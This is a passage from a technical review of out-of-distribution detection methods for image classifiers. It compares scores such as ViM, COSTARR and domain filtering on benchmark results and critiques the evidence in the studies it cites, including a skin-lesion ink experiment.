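Cook and colleagues also added this ratio to the training loss so that the network would learn to separate familiar inputs from novel ones. Their account of this step is inconsistent, because minimizing the loss as printed pushes familiar images into the null space, but their test flags images there as novel.

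They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with five known and five novel classes, averaging the results over all 252 ways to divide the ten. Classification accuracy hardly changed, and the method beat several standard outlier detectors but did worse than nearest-neighbor distance and two others. The test was also easier than it looks, because their small classifier took its inputs from a larger network that had trained on all ten classes, so those inputs already distinguished the "novel" ones.

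*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the same ratio to an ImageNet network without retraining it. The ratio separated ImageNet photographs from close-ups of textures with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.811 for the energy score.

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, has 768 activations for 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its output layer may have no null space. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the softmax score can lose information even then, because it reduces all the logits to a single number. At any given input, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions have no first-order effect on the score. The same is true of every smooth score that consists of one number, including the Mahalanobis distance, so this isn't a weakness of softmax in particular. A score's usefulness depends on whether the direction it responds to separates good inputs from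 bad ones.

### ViM and the residual

Wang and colleagues' method, ViM, replaces the null space with a subspace chosen from the training data, so it also works when there are more classes than activations. It turns the leftover part of the activations into a logit for an imaginary class of novel inputs.

They first shift the activations so that the output layer's constant terms disappear. They then find the directions in which the training activations are largest, and keep 1,000 of them for networks with more than 1,500 activations and 512 for smaller ones. The residual $r$ is the part of $z$ outside these main directions. Its length becomes the extra logit:

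$$\ell_0 = \alpha \lVert r \rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{mean largest logit on training images}}{\text{mean residual length on training images}}$$

The score is the softmax probability of the imaginary class:

$$s_{\text{ViM}} = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0} + \sum_c e^{\ell_c}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales the extra logit to the same average size as the largest real one. Suppose the training inputs in the two-feature example all have activations of $(4, 0.1)$ or $(4, -0.1)$. The main direction is then the first axis, the mean residual length is 0.1, and $\alpha$ is $8/0.1 = 80$. The known input gets an extra logit of 8, equal to its largest real logit, and a score of about 0.5 if the other classes have much lower logits. The novel input gets an extra logit of 480 and a score of almost exactly 1.

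ViM ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha\lVert r \rVert - s_{\text{energy}}$, so it effectively combines the energy score with the residual. Wang and colleagues tested all three scores on BiT, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes. The table gives each score's AUROC.

| Novel images | Energy | Residual | ViM | Mean residual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.989 | 8.16 |
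| ImageNet-O (images that fool classifiers) | 0.636 | 0.816 | 0.839 | 5.16 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.915 | 5.04 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.893 | 4.65 |

ViM beat both of its parts, the residual and the energy score, on every set. On its own, the residual worked best on textures, where the residuals were longest, and worst on plants, where they were shortest. Another score, based only on the output probabilities, beat ViM on plants with an AUROC of 0.930. Adding the residual to the energy score helped most on ImageNet-O, but results on that set somewhat overstate the residual's value because it consists of images that another network had classified confidently. On ViT-B/16, which was also trained on a much larger image collection, ViM raised the average AUROC only from 0.949 to 0.962.

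ViM uses the residual's length but ignores its direction. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues found that the direction also carries information. They used a different residual, the part of $z$ perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector. Among familiar images of one class, these residuals tend to point the same way, while a novel image assigned to that class has a residual that points elsewhere. About 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the usual direction $\mu_\perp^{(c)}$. The score is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the new image's residual:

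$$s_{\text{res}} = \cos\!\big(z_\perp,\, \mu_\perp^{(\hat y)}\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Combining this with the energy score raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.849 across five pairings of network and dataset. Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores should fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of $z$. Perpendicular directions can still carry related information, though, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40.

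The residual seems to add less when the goal is to catch a classifier's ordinary mistakes. Shin and Kim measured how far an image's residual lies from those of correctly classified training images. When they used this distance alone, comparing the image only with those of its predicted class, instead of all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with the softmax score, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the softmax score already contained most of the same information.

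What remained was still useful. The combination matched or beat the softmax score's AUROC in 379 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. But the gains were small where softmax already worked well. The gains were 0.42 and 0.08 points for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed mainly in the quality of their softmax scores.

### Cleaner tests and plain white images

Many of the usual test sets contain objects that the classifier knows. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports an inspection of 400 images from each of several collections, which found an ImageNet object in 59.5% of one popular set of scenes and in about 20% of the texture images that Wang and colleagues used. Such tests penalize a monitor for correctly accepting a photograph of a zebra whose official label is "striped". Removing these images lowered the measured error rates, more for the Mahalanobis distance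 than for the softmax score.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked by eye that no image showed an ImageNet object. For all but one of the networks they tested on it, the best monitor used the penultimate activations, not just the logits.

They also tried images that any monitor ought to flag, such as plain black, white or gray rectangles, which a broken camera might produce. They set each monitor to accept 95% of familiar images. On a ViT, ViM accepted every white image, while the softmax score flagged them all. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and gray image, while the softmax score accepted none. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several such tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

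A likely reason is that an image with almost no content activates the network very little, so its residual is short and its activations lie near the center of the training data. Cosine scores, which ignore length, did much better, with several failures on only 7 of the 26 networks.

### COSTARR and the attenuation hypothesis

Few output weights are exactly zero, so an output layer can shrink a feature without removing it. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *COSTARR*. In the networks they examined, every feature had a substantial weight for some class and a weight close to zero for another. The small weights help tell the known classes apart, but they also shrink unusual activations that could reveal a novel object. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis and conclude that a monitor should read the features both before and after the weights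 shrink them.

Their method multiplies each activation by its weight for the predicted class but does not add up the products. This gives a vector of weighted features:

$$h_c = z \odot w_c = (z_1 w_{c,1},\, z_2 w_{c,2},\, \dots)$$

It then joins the raw and weighted features into one long vector, $q_c = (z, h_c)$, and compares it with the average $\bar q_c$ of that vector over correctly classified training images of the class. The final score also includes the largest logit, rescaled to a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

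$$s_{\text{COSTARR}} = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(q_{\hat y},\, \bar q_{\hat y})\big)$$

A low similarity score marks an input as suspicious. In the two-feature example, the known input's joined vector is $(4, 0.1, 8, 0)$. If that is also the class average, the known input scores 1. The novel input's vector is $(4, 6, 8, 0)$, which scores 0.92. It would score 0.79 on the raw features alone and 1 on the weighted features alone, because both inputs have the same weighted features. When the relevant weight is zero, adding the weighted features therefore makes the novel input look less suspicious, and they can help only if they carry some other useful difference.

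COSTARR works well on real images. In one ImageNet class, known images had an average logit of 9.0, and NINCO images that the network confidently assigned to the class averaged 8.1. The two groups' COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. On Hiera-H, a large recent network, COSTARR separated NINCO from ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.835 for the softmax score. On the older ResNet-50, the figures were 0.816 and 0.768.

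To find out which parts of the method mattered, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested versions with some parts removed. They used a measure that combines detection with classification. As the threshold varies, it tracks the share of familiar images that the monitor accepts and the classifier also labels correctly, against the share of novel images that the monitor accepts. The area under that curve is the score, so even a perfect monitor cannot score higher than the classifier's accuracy. These are the results on NINCO:

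| Version | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Raw features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without logits | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Both, with logits | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the attenuation hypothesis. The ResNet-50 column seems to support them, because the weighted features score only 0.365 alone and the raw ones do much better. But the versions without logits also choose the class, by picking the one whose average is most similar. If the weighted features often lead to the wrong class, their score falls even if they detect novelty well, so the score doesn't show how much novelty information the weights removed.

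On Hiera-H, the raw features beat the weighted ones by only 0.002, and using both with logits adds another 0.003. The weighted features beat the softmax score by almost as much as the raw ones do, which suggests that small weights don't hide most of the signs of novelty. The logit may lose more information by adding the products than by shrinking the features. For example, weighted features of $(8, 0)$ and $(5, 3)$ both add up to 8, but a monitor can still tell them apart by comparing them with the class average. On this network, most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the whole pattern of features with what is usual for the class, and it matters little whether the monitor does this before or after weighting.

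### When the feature is gone

None of these scores can recover a discarded feature. If an earlier layer had set the second activation to zero, the known and novel inputs in the example would both have the activations $(4, 0)$, and the null-space score, ViM and COSTARR would each give the two inputs the same value. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM depends on the quality of the original network's features.

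Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to get around this by checking how much of the input the network's features account for. They used a B-cos network, whose entire computation on a given image $x$ reduces to a single linear map. For a chosen output, that map is a vector $\theta(x)$ with one entry for each entry of the image, and training pushes it to resemble the parts of the image that produced the output. The novelty score measures how poorly this explanation matches the image:

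$$s_{\text{new}} = 1 - \cos\big(\theta(x),\, x\big)$$

If an image consisted of two values, $(3, 4)$, and the explanation was $(3, 0)$, the cosine between them would be 0.6 and the novelty score would be 0.4. Sivaprasad and Fritz add the novelty score to a familiarity score, which is the sum of the distances to the two nearest training activation vectors.

An unexplained part of an image need not be novel. Familiar images have unexplained parts too, since a dog classifier may rightly ignore the lawn in every photograph. Sivaprasad and Fritz compute the score from the image itself only when they want to find small visual defects. To detect new kinds of object, they compute it from the activations of a later layer, so it can't recover anything that earlier layers have discarded.

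The combined score improved modestly on earlier methods, with an average AUROC of 0.946 over eight benchmarks, compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method. The paper gives its average as 0.953, which does not match the eight results. On photographs of manufacturing defects, the combined score reached 0.893, up from 0.864, but a method that compares small patches of the image with patches from normal products reached 0.991 without any explicit novelty score. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer missed anomalies on three benchmarks, but they chose the thresholds with knowledge of the correct answers, and they describe the errors as false negatives in some places and false positives in others.

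Changing what the network learns is a more reliable remedy. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same 10 plus 80 more, then tested both on 10 classes that neither had seen. They used only the logits of the original 10 classes as the monitor's score. The extra training classes raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Many features became more specialized, so novel objects were less likely to activate the ones the known classes relied on. The Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of only 0.588 on the network trained on 90 classes.

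When a monitor fails, it isn't always clear whether the network needs new training or the monitor needs a better score. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a Mahalanobis monitor on a ViT accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions. A ViT trained to name the classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes fur seals, identified 92% of the photographs correctly. The monitored ViT had also trained on that collection before it trained on the thousand classes. The later training may have removed the difference between the two animals from the activations, or the difference may still be there but have too little weight in the Mahalanobis distance to affect the result.

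## An experiment on what image monitors overlook

If a monitor inherits blind spots from its task model, they should depend on which features that model learned to detect. Anthony and colleagues tested this mainly on classifiers that label photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Some photographs contain ink unrelated to the diagnosis. A Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though one would expect black ink to stand out more against reddish-brown lesions.

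Anthony and colleagues call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a 1999 experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. *How not to be Seen* (Most, Simons and colleagues, 2001) found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles the ones they are watching.

### Ink and color charts

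The classifiers trained on 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or color charts, which are colored patches that appear beside the lesion in some pictures. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influenced an output, highlighted the lesion. Anthony and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.8% on new photographs without these artifacts and 74.3% on photographs with them, which is a good reason to flag photographs that contain the artifacts.

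The team annotated 11,355 images from three public datasets by the color of the artifact. Nearly all were skin photographs. To decide which colors resemble a lesion, they used the three numbers that give a color's amounts of red, green and blue. The average lesion is (176, 116, 77), so an artifact with the color $(R, G, B)$ differs from it by

$$d = \sqrt{(R-176)^2 + (G-116)^2 + (B-77)^2}$$

A chart counted as similar if this distance was below 90. The distance was 43 for orange charts, 81 for red and 86 for yellow, compared with 100 for white and 124 for black. Among the inks, only red counted as similar, while green, purple and black did not.

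They compared 40 monitors in 3,795 settings, which differed in the layer a monitor reads, among other things. They trained each classifier 25 times to average out chance differences between runs. The table shows how much lower AUROC was for dissimilar artifacts than for similar ones. Its figures are for ResNet-18, a small image network, and are averaged over ink and charts.

| Kind of monitor | Number | Mean drop (points) | Range |
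|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based (reads hidden layers) | 17 | 7.1 | 1.5 to 15.8 |
| Confidence-based (uses the output or penultimate layer) | 13 | 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| Changes how the classifier trains | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 to 14.7 |
| External (uses a separate model) | 5 | 6.8 | −2.3 to 13.9 |

AUROC was lower for dissimilar artifacts with 37 of the 40 monitors.

The photographs with red charts might be unusual in some other way, such as coming from a different clinic. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues digitally recolored the charts but kept their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average lesion color. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938 for the charts turned black and rose from 0.954 to 0.961 for the lesion-colored ones. All 30 feature-based and confidence-based monitors did better on the lesion-colored copies than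 on the black ones, so the chart's color makes a difference.

### How much depends on 22 photographs

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Anthony and colleagues list only 22 photographs in their supplement that contain red ink and no other color, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. The charts are a more reliable test, with 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar images. Averaging the individual monitors' results separately for each test shows a different pattern from the overall means.

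| Test | Kind of monitor | AUROC, similar | AUROC, dissimilar | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | Feature-based | 0.746 | 0.625 | 12.1 |
| Ink | Confidence-based | 0.716 | 0.706 | 1.0 |
| Charts | Feature-based | 0.822 | 0.801 | 2.1 |
| Charts | Confidence-based | 0.622 | 0.602 | 2.0 |
| Recolored charts | Feature-based | 0.805 | 0.768 | 3.7 |
| Recolored charts | Confidence-based | 0.655 | 0.613 | 4.2 |

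On the charts, feature-based and confidence-based monitors lose about the same amount, and on the recolored copies the confidence-based ones lose slightly more. The finding that feature-based monitors lose more therefore comes from the ink test, where the similar group has 22 images. Some feature-based monitors scored above 0.9 on the charts, which left their scores less room to vary. But the paper's narrow margins of error don't settle whether feature-based monitors lose more, because they reflect repeated training runs and not the small number of red-ink photographs.

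Anthony and colleagues also chose the best setting separately for each kind of artifact, whereas a monitor in use has to apply one setting to everything. For the Mahalanobis distance, they chose among 66 layers, and the best of 66 results on 22 images is probably a little too high by chance. In some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Choosing the best setting can't explain the whole effect, though, because one feature-based monitor with only one setting still lost 13.8 points on ink.

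Two other architectures gave similar results on the same ink photographs. The Mahalanobis distance lost 27.6 points on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 10.1 on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. On the charts it lost only 0.3 points with either model.

Tests on industrial photographs point the same way but are even smaller. For metal nuts marked with ink, the nearest-neighbor monitor's AUROC was 0.710 for one color and 0.369 for the other. There were only eight photographs of each, and the two inks were almost equally far from the color of the metal, at distances of 41 and 45. The supplement is also inconsistent about which ink counts as similar.

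### Bright and dark hearts

Anthony and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether the effect depends on which features the classifier uses. The classifiers learned to recognize an enlarged heart, which looks bright on an X-ray. The team then added squares to the test images at random positions, each covering 1% of the image, and varied the squares' brightness. The Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC was on average 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest.

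They then cut the brightness of the heart to a third in the training images, kept its texture, and trained new classifiers. The preference reversed, and AUROC was now 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review of research on people, conjectures that radiologists searching for something light might also notice light anomalies more often than dark ones.

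The reversal is the study's best evidence that the blind spot depends on training. However, darkening the hearts changed both what the classifier had to look for and how every familiar image looked, so the reversal doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the images. A cleaner test would use the same X-rays throughout and train some classifiers to judge the heart and others the lungs.

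This distinction matters because two external monitors, Deep SVDD and foreign patch interpolation, each lost at least 10 points on dissimilar artifacts. Deep SVDD trains its own network to map all familiar images close to a single point, and foreign patch interpolation trains one to spot patches that come from another image. Neither network learns to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, but both trained on the same lesion photographs as the classifier, so part of the cause may be those photographs and not the classification task. RealNVP also lost at least 10 points, but it is external only in a loose sense because it models the classifier's own activations.

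The two external monitors without an average drop use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They add noise to a photograph, have the model rebuild it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. Their AUROCs were higher for dissimilar artifacts than for similar ones, by 0.6 and 2.3 points. This approach is slow. One of the two monitors took almost 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance.

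### Directions with high variance

Anthony and colleagues suspect that the large drops on feature-based monitors come from how these monitors weight activations. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to shifts along directions in which familiar images already vary widely. If an artifact's color shifts the activations along those directions, even an odd color barely raises the score.

To check this, they split the activations of an early ResNet-18 layer into principal directions $v_k$, each with its own variance $\lambda_k$. For each direction they calculated how well the value of $v_k \cdot z$ separates similar artifacts from dissimilar ones:

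$$I_k = \max(A_k,\; 1 - A_k)$$

Here $A_k$ is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart, so a direction with a higher $I_k$ separates them better, whichever group has the larger values. Directions with more variance tended to have a higher $I_k$. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.47, so other factors probably matter too.

The account explains why black ink gains little from its unusual color, but not why red ink scores higher. Suppose familiar activations have a variance of 100 along a color direction, and that black ink shifts them by 10 and red ink by 2. Black adds $10^2/100 = 1$ to the score and red adds $2^2/100 = 0.04$, so black still scores higher. Red can score higher only if it shifts the activations more than black does along some other direction. If red ink, but not black, also shifts them by 0.2 along a direction with a variance of 0.01, that adds 4 to red's score and puts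 it above black's. This is plausible, since a classifier trained on lesions may react strongly to anything lesion-colored in the wrong place, but Anthony and colleagues did not test it.

The nearest-neighbor monitor does not divide by variance, yet it lost 15.6 points on ink. High variance could still contribute to that loss, because an image that shifts along a direction in which training images vary widely may land close to one of them.

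### Removing five directions

As a first repair, Anthony and colleagues tried color jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Heavy jitter cut the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. The Mahalanobis distance monitor improved by more than 10 points for both groups of ink, to 0.873 and 0.752, but most of the gap between the groups remained. The maximum softmax probability monitor got much worse at detecting red ink, falling from 0.698 to 0.584, and slightly better at detecting the other colors.

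The second repair worked better. They took the five directions with the highest $I_k$ and removed them from the activations before computing the score. If the columns of $U$ are those five directions, the monitor reads

$$z' = (I - UU^\top)\,z$$

where $UU^\top z$ is the part of $z$ that lies along them. Anthony and colleagues chose the directions with the help of the color charts, then tested the repair on ink. The table includes two monitors based on the size of the activation vector, feature norm and negative-aware norm, and XOOD-M, which looks at extreme activation values.

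| Monitor | Similar ink, before | After | Dissimilar ink, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.758 |
| Feature norm | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.529 | 0.745 |
| Negative-aware norm | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.485 | 0.768 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.610 |

For three of the four monitors, the repair almost closed the gap and barely affected the detection of red ink. Removing directions cannot add information, so the activations must already have contained the signs of black and purple ink that these monitors now detect. Much of this blind spot was therefore an unread feature, which the classifier had kept but the monitor had weighted badly. Cook and colleagues' null-space score, which weights the activations differently, had an AUROC of 0.750 for both groups of ink without any repair, though it did little better than guessing on the charts.

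Choosing directions for the repair requires example photographs of artifacts in both similar and dissimilar colors, which a designer may not have. The results also depend heavily on the number of directions. With two, the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC for dissimilar ink was only 0.670, and with ten, its AUROC for red ink fell to 0.537. With twenty, the monitor did worse than guessing on both. The choice of five is based on these same ink results, so they may overstate how well the repair would work on a new artifact. Both artifacts in the test also differed in color, and a repair chosen this way might not help with an unusual shape or texture.

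### Unusual images and wrong diagnoses

Confidence-based monitors were steadier on ink, but many of them detected few artifacts of any color, averaging about 0.6 on the charts. One reason is that a mark can make a classifier more confident, in which case a monitor that looks for low confidence will let the image through. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) found this in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* by comparing 478 skin photographs and breast ultrasounds that contained rulers or written annotations with copies from which they had removed the marks.

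These monitors were better at catching wrong diagnoses. On the ultrasounds, the softmax score separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.527 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better at separating images with annotations from images without them, with an AUROC of 0.771 compared with 0.558 for the softmax score. Some of the diagnoses that the softmax monitor accepted were correct only because of the annotation, and might be wrong in a hospital that annotates its images differently. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both monitors in turn, which gave more reliable diagnoses but rejected more images.

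### Larger models

Anthony and colleagues left out foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. One example is CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. The training data of such models probably include these public datasets or similar artifacts, which would make the test unfair. The study's classifiers started from random weights and trained only on the images for their task, so the results do not show whether monitors that read a large pretrained model would have the same weakness.

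The nearest evidence on larger models concerns what they mention in their answers. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology cases that each paired a lung nodule with a second, more urgent finding, such as air under the diaphragm. When Shin asked four language models for all significant findings, they mentioned the second one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, in 48%. Shin accepts that the models were following instructions, and argues that the people who missed the gorilla were also following instructions.

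The models could report the finding, so the narrow request had not made it undetectable. Shin tried a separate critic with an open-ended instruction. In 24 test cases, the critic restored every finding the first answer had left out. Shin did not examine activations or test an OOD monitor.

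## Adding features from a model trained on something else

When training has discarded the features that would show an input is new, a monitor can use features from a network trained on something else. In the colon slide test, a nearest-neighbor monitor using features from the broadly trained DINOv2 caught 95% of handwritten digits with almost no false alarms, compared with 26.7% when it used the task model's features.

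### Domain filtering

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues build a two-stage monitor on this result and call the method domain filtering. The first stage uses a small version of DINOv2 with frozen weights, so it isn't trained further on the slides. The designer runs every training image through it and stores the activation vectors. A new image's score is the distance from its activation vector to the 50th-nearest stored vector ($k = 50$). Using the 50th neighbor instead of the first prevents a few stray training images from giving a foreign image a low score. The designer sets a threshold $t$ so that 99% of the training images score below it. Any new image that scores above $t$ triggers the alarm immediately. Every other image goes to the second stage, an ordinary monitor, such as the Mahalanobis distance, that uses the task model's activations and has its own threshold.

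The first stage looks for out-of-domain images, and the second looks for new classes within the domain. The method assumes that no legitimate input comes from another domain, and it requires running a second network on every image.

Yang and colleagues argue that averaging the two scores, a simpler design, would worsen detection of any kind of novelty that one of the scores detects badly. Suppose both scores are scaled so that ordinary slides have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two vary independently. Slides of a new tissue type average 3 on the task model's score but 0 on the encoder's, with the same spread. The task model's score alone separates them from ordinary slides with an AUROC of 0.983. Averaging halves the difference to 1.5 but shrinks the spread only to 0.71, so AUROC falls to 0.933. A filter would remove a digit that scores 10 on the encoder but pass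 nearly all the new slides to the second stage, which scores them without the encoder.

In this example, averaging would barely harm digit detection, because a difference of 10 is still large when halved. It would do more harm to in-domain detection, where the differences are smaller. For this reason, Yang and colleagues argue for filtering, but they don't report a direct comparison with averaging.

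### Results on Domain Bench

To test the method, Yang and colleagues assembled Domain Bench, a collection of 11 datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite images, butterflies, playing cards or diseased leaves. For each dataset, they held out a third of the classes to serve as novel in-domain images, trained a classifier on the rest, and repeated this five times with different held-out classes. The out-of-domain images were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, assorted small photographs and chest X-rays.

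The table gives the false-alarm version of FPR@95, in percent. The task model is a ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet and then on the dataset in question. The averages cover ten datasets because Yang and colleagues left out the rock photographs as an outlier.

| Monitor | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
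| Nearest neighbor | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Frozen encoder alone | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Filter, then nearest neighbor | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 60.0 | 11.8 |

Adding the filter to the nearest-neighbor monitor cut out-of-domain false alarms by about nine-tenths and made almost no difference in-domain. The out-of-domain improvement appeared in all five runs on every dataset. The filter can also greatly improve a monitor that performs badly on foreign images. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large activations before it computes the logits. On the colon slides, it had the lowest in-domain error of any monitor, at 39.0%, but its out-of-domain error was 61.2%. Adding the filter raised the in-domain error to 40.6% and cut the out-of-domain error to 0.7%.

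The last row of the table is puzzling. On colon slides, the encoder alone caught 95% of out-of-domain images with practically no false alarms, so a threshold that passes 99% of slides should catch at least as many. The combined error should then have been about 1% whatever the second stage did, but it was 0.2% with a nearest-neighbor second stage and 6.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. The software probably merged the two scores into one number so that an ordinary slide with a large Mahalanobis distance could rank above an image the filter had flagged. If so, the 11.8% reflects a flaw in the implementation, and the method itself should do better.

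DINOv2 trained on so many photographs that it may have already seen images like the supposedly foreign ones. Yang and colleagues included the chest X-rays to address this, because they regard both X-rays and tissue slides as unfamiliar to DINOv2. DINOv2 told the two apart with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 12.4% for a nearest-neighbor monitor on the task model. This shows that the method can work outside everyday photography, though one pair of medical datasets isn't enough to tell how DINOv2 would handle every unfamiliar kind of image.

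### The rock photographs and the false-alarm floor

On the rock dataset, the filter reduced out-of-domain error only from 61.8% to 52.5% with a nearest-neighbor second stage. But the frozen encoder alone had an error of 6.6%, so its activations contained the signal.

The high error came from the threshold, which was about 1.78 for rocks, compared with 0.47 for colon slides and 1.08 for food. The threshold has to be high enough to pass 99% of the training set, and the odd photographs in this collection, such as the marble countertop, lie far from the others. Each classifier trained on about 1,250 rock photographs, so the threshold could exclude only a dozen of them. Any further outliers pushed it up, which let many foreign images pass too. When Yang and colleagues lowered the required share to 98%, the error fell to 27.9%.

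Lowering the share of training images that the filter passes causes more false alarms. If the filter passes 99% of them, it will also flag about 1% of new familiar images, and no second stage can reverse those alarms. At 98%, the minimum false-alarm rate is about 2%. Raising the share to 99.9% lowers the minimum to 0.1%, but on the other ten datasets this increased the average out-of-domain error from 2.5% to 7.7%. The best setting therefore depends on how many odd images the training set contains, which a designer can check by looking at the images with the largest distances. Yang and colleagues suggest asking at that point whether the dataset has a single domain.

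Some results on Domain Bench, such as the 0.2% on colon slides, are below the floor. With FPR@95, the evaluator can choose a new cutoff after seeing the novel images, and that cutoff can be stricter than the filter's own threshold. A hospital that ran the filter as described should expect closer to 1%.

### Teacher-guided training

Running a second network adds computation for every image. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by using a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher during training, so that the task model, as the student, learns the outside signal itself.

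The teacher's activations $u(x)$ partly reflect the classes, which the student learns about anyway. The method therefore removes the directions that separate the class means. Let $\mu$ be the teacher's mean activation vector over the training images and $P_{\text{cls}}$ the projection onto the differences between its class means and $\mu$. What remains is a residual:

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu)$$

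Suppose the teacher had only two features. One differs between tissue types, and the other measures how dark the stain is, which on average is the same for every type. The projection would remove the first feature and keep the second.

A small extra network $h$ then tries to predict this residual from the student's activations $z$, and the training loss penalizes the student for poor predictions:

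$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, and $\lambda$, normally 1, sets the weight of the second term. The student has to retain some information about the darkness of the stain to predict it, even though tissue type doesn't depend on it. After training, the designer discards both the teacher and the extra network, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

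Yang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including the rocks. The table shows the average FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 student with ordinary training and with teacher-guided training.

| Score | Out-of-domain, ordinary | Out-of-domain, guided | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| ViM | 26.4 | 15.7 | 70.1 | 60.7 |
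| Nearest neighbor | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |

Out-of-domain error fell by 11 to 12 points for the three scores computed from the activations. (The paper's summary gives 12.9 points for nearest neighbor, but its averages imply 12.3.) In-domain detection also improved, which a filter cannot achieve. Classification accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, fell by 4.1 on yoga poses, and changed little on most of the others. The activations also spread over more directions, with effective rank rising from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon slides and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses, although it fell on garbage.

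The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the score. On satellite images, raising it from 1 to 2 cut ReAct's out-of-domain error from 28.7% to 14.6% but increased the energy score's error from 10.3% to 19.8%. A designer without examples of novel images would have trouble choosing $\lambda$.

Even with guidance, the student performs far worse than the teacher. A Mahalanobis monitor had an out-of-domain error of 1.1% on the frozen teacher and 13.9% on the guided ResNet-50. When the student was a copy of DINOv2, guidance hardly helped, reducing the error from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher can add little to a student that started from the same weights. But that student started with all the teacher's features and only had to keep them, so this doesn't explain why its final error was 21.5%.

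Part of the reason may be that the student is trained on the teacher's activations only for training images. The ideal sign of novelty would be a teacher feature that has the same value for every slide and a different value for every digit. Subtracting the mean makes that feature zero for every slide, so the loss doesn't train the student to keep it. Guided training can preserve only features that vary among the slides, such as the darkness of the stain, and it helps with digits only to the extent that they affect those features. A filter that uses the teacher's activations directly doesn't have this limitation.

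### New classes that the encoder cannot distinguish

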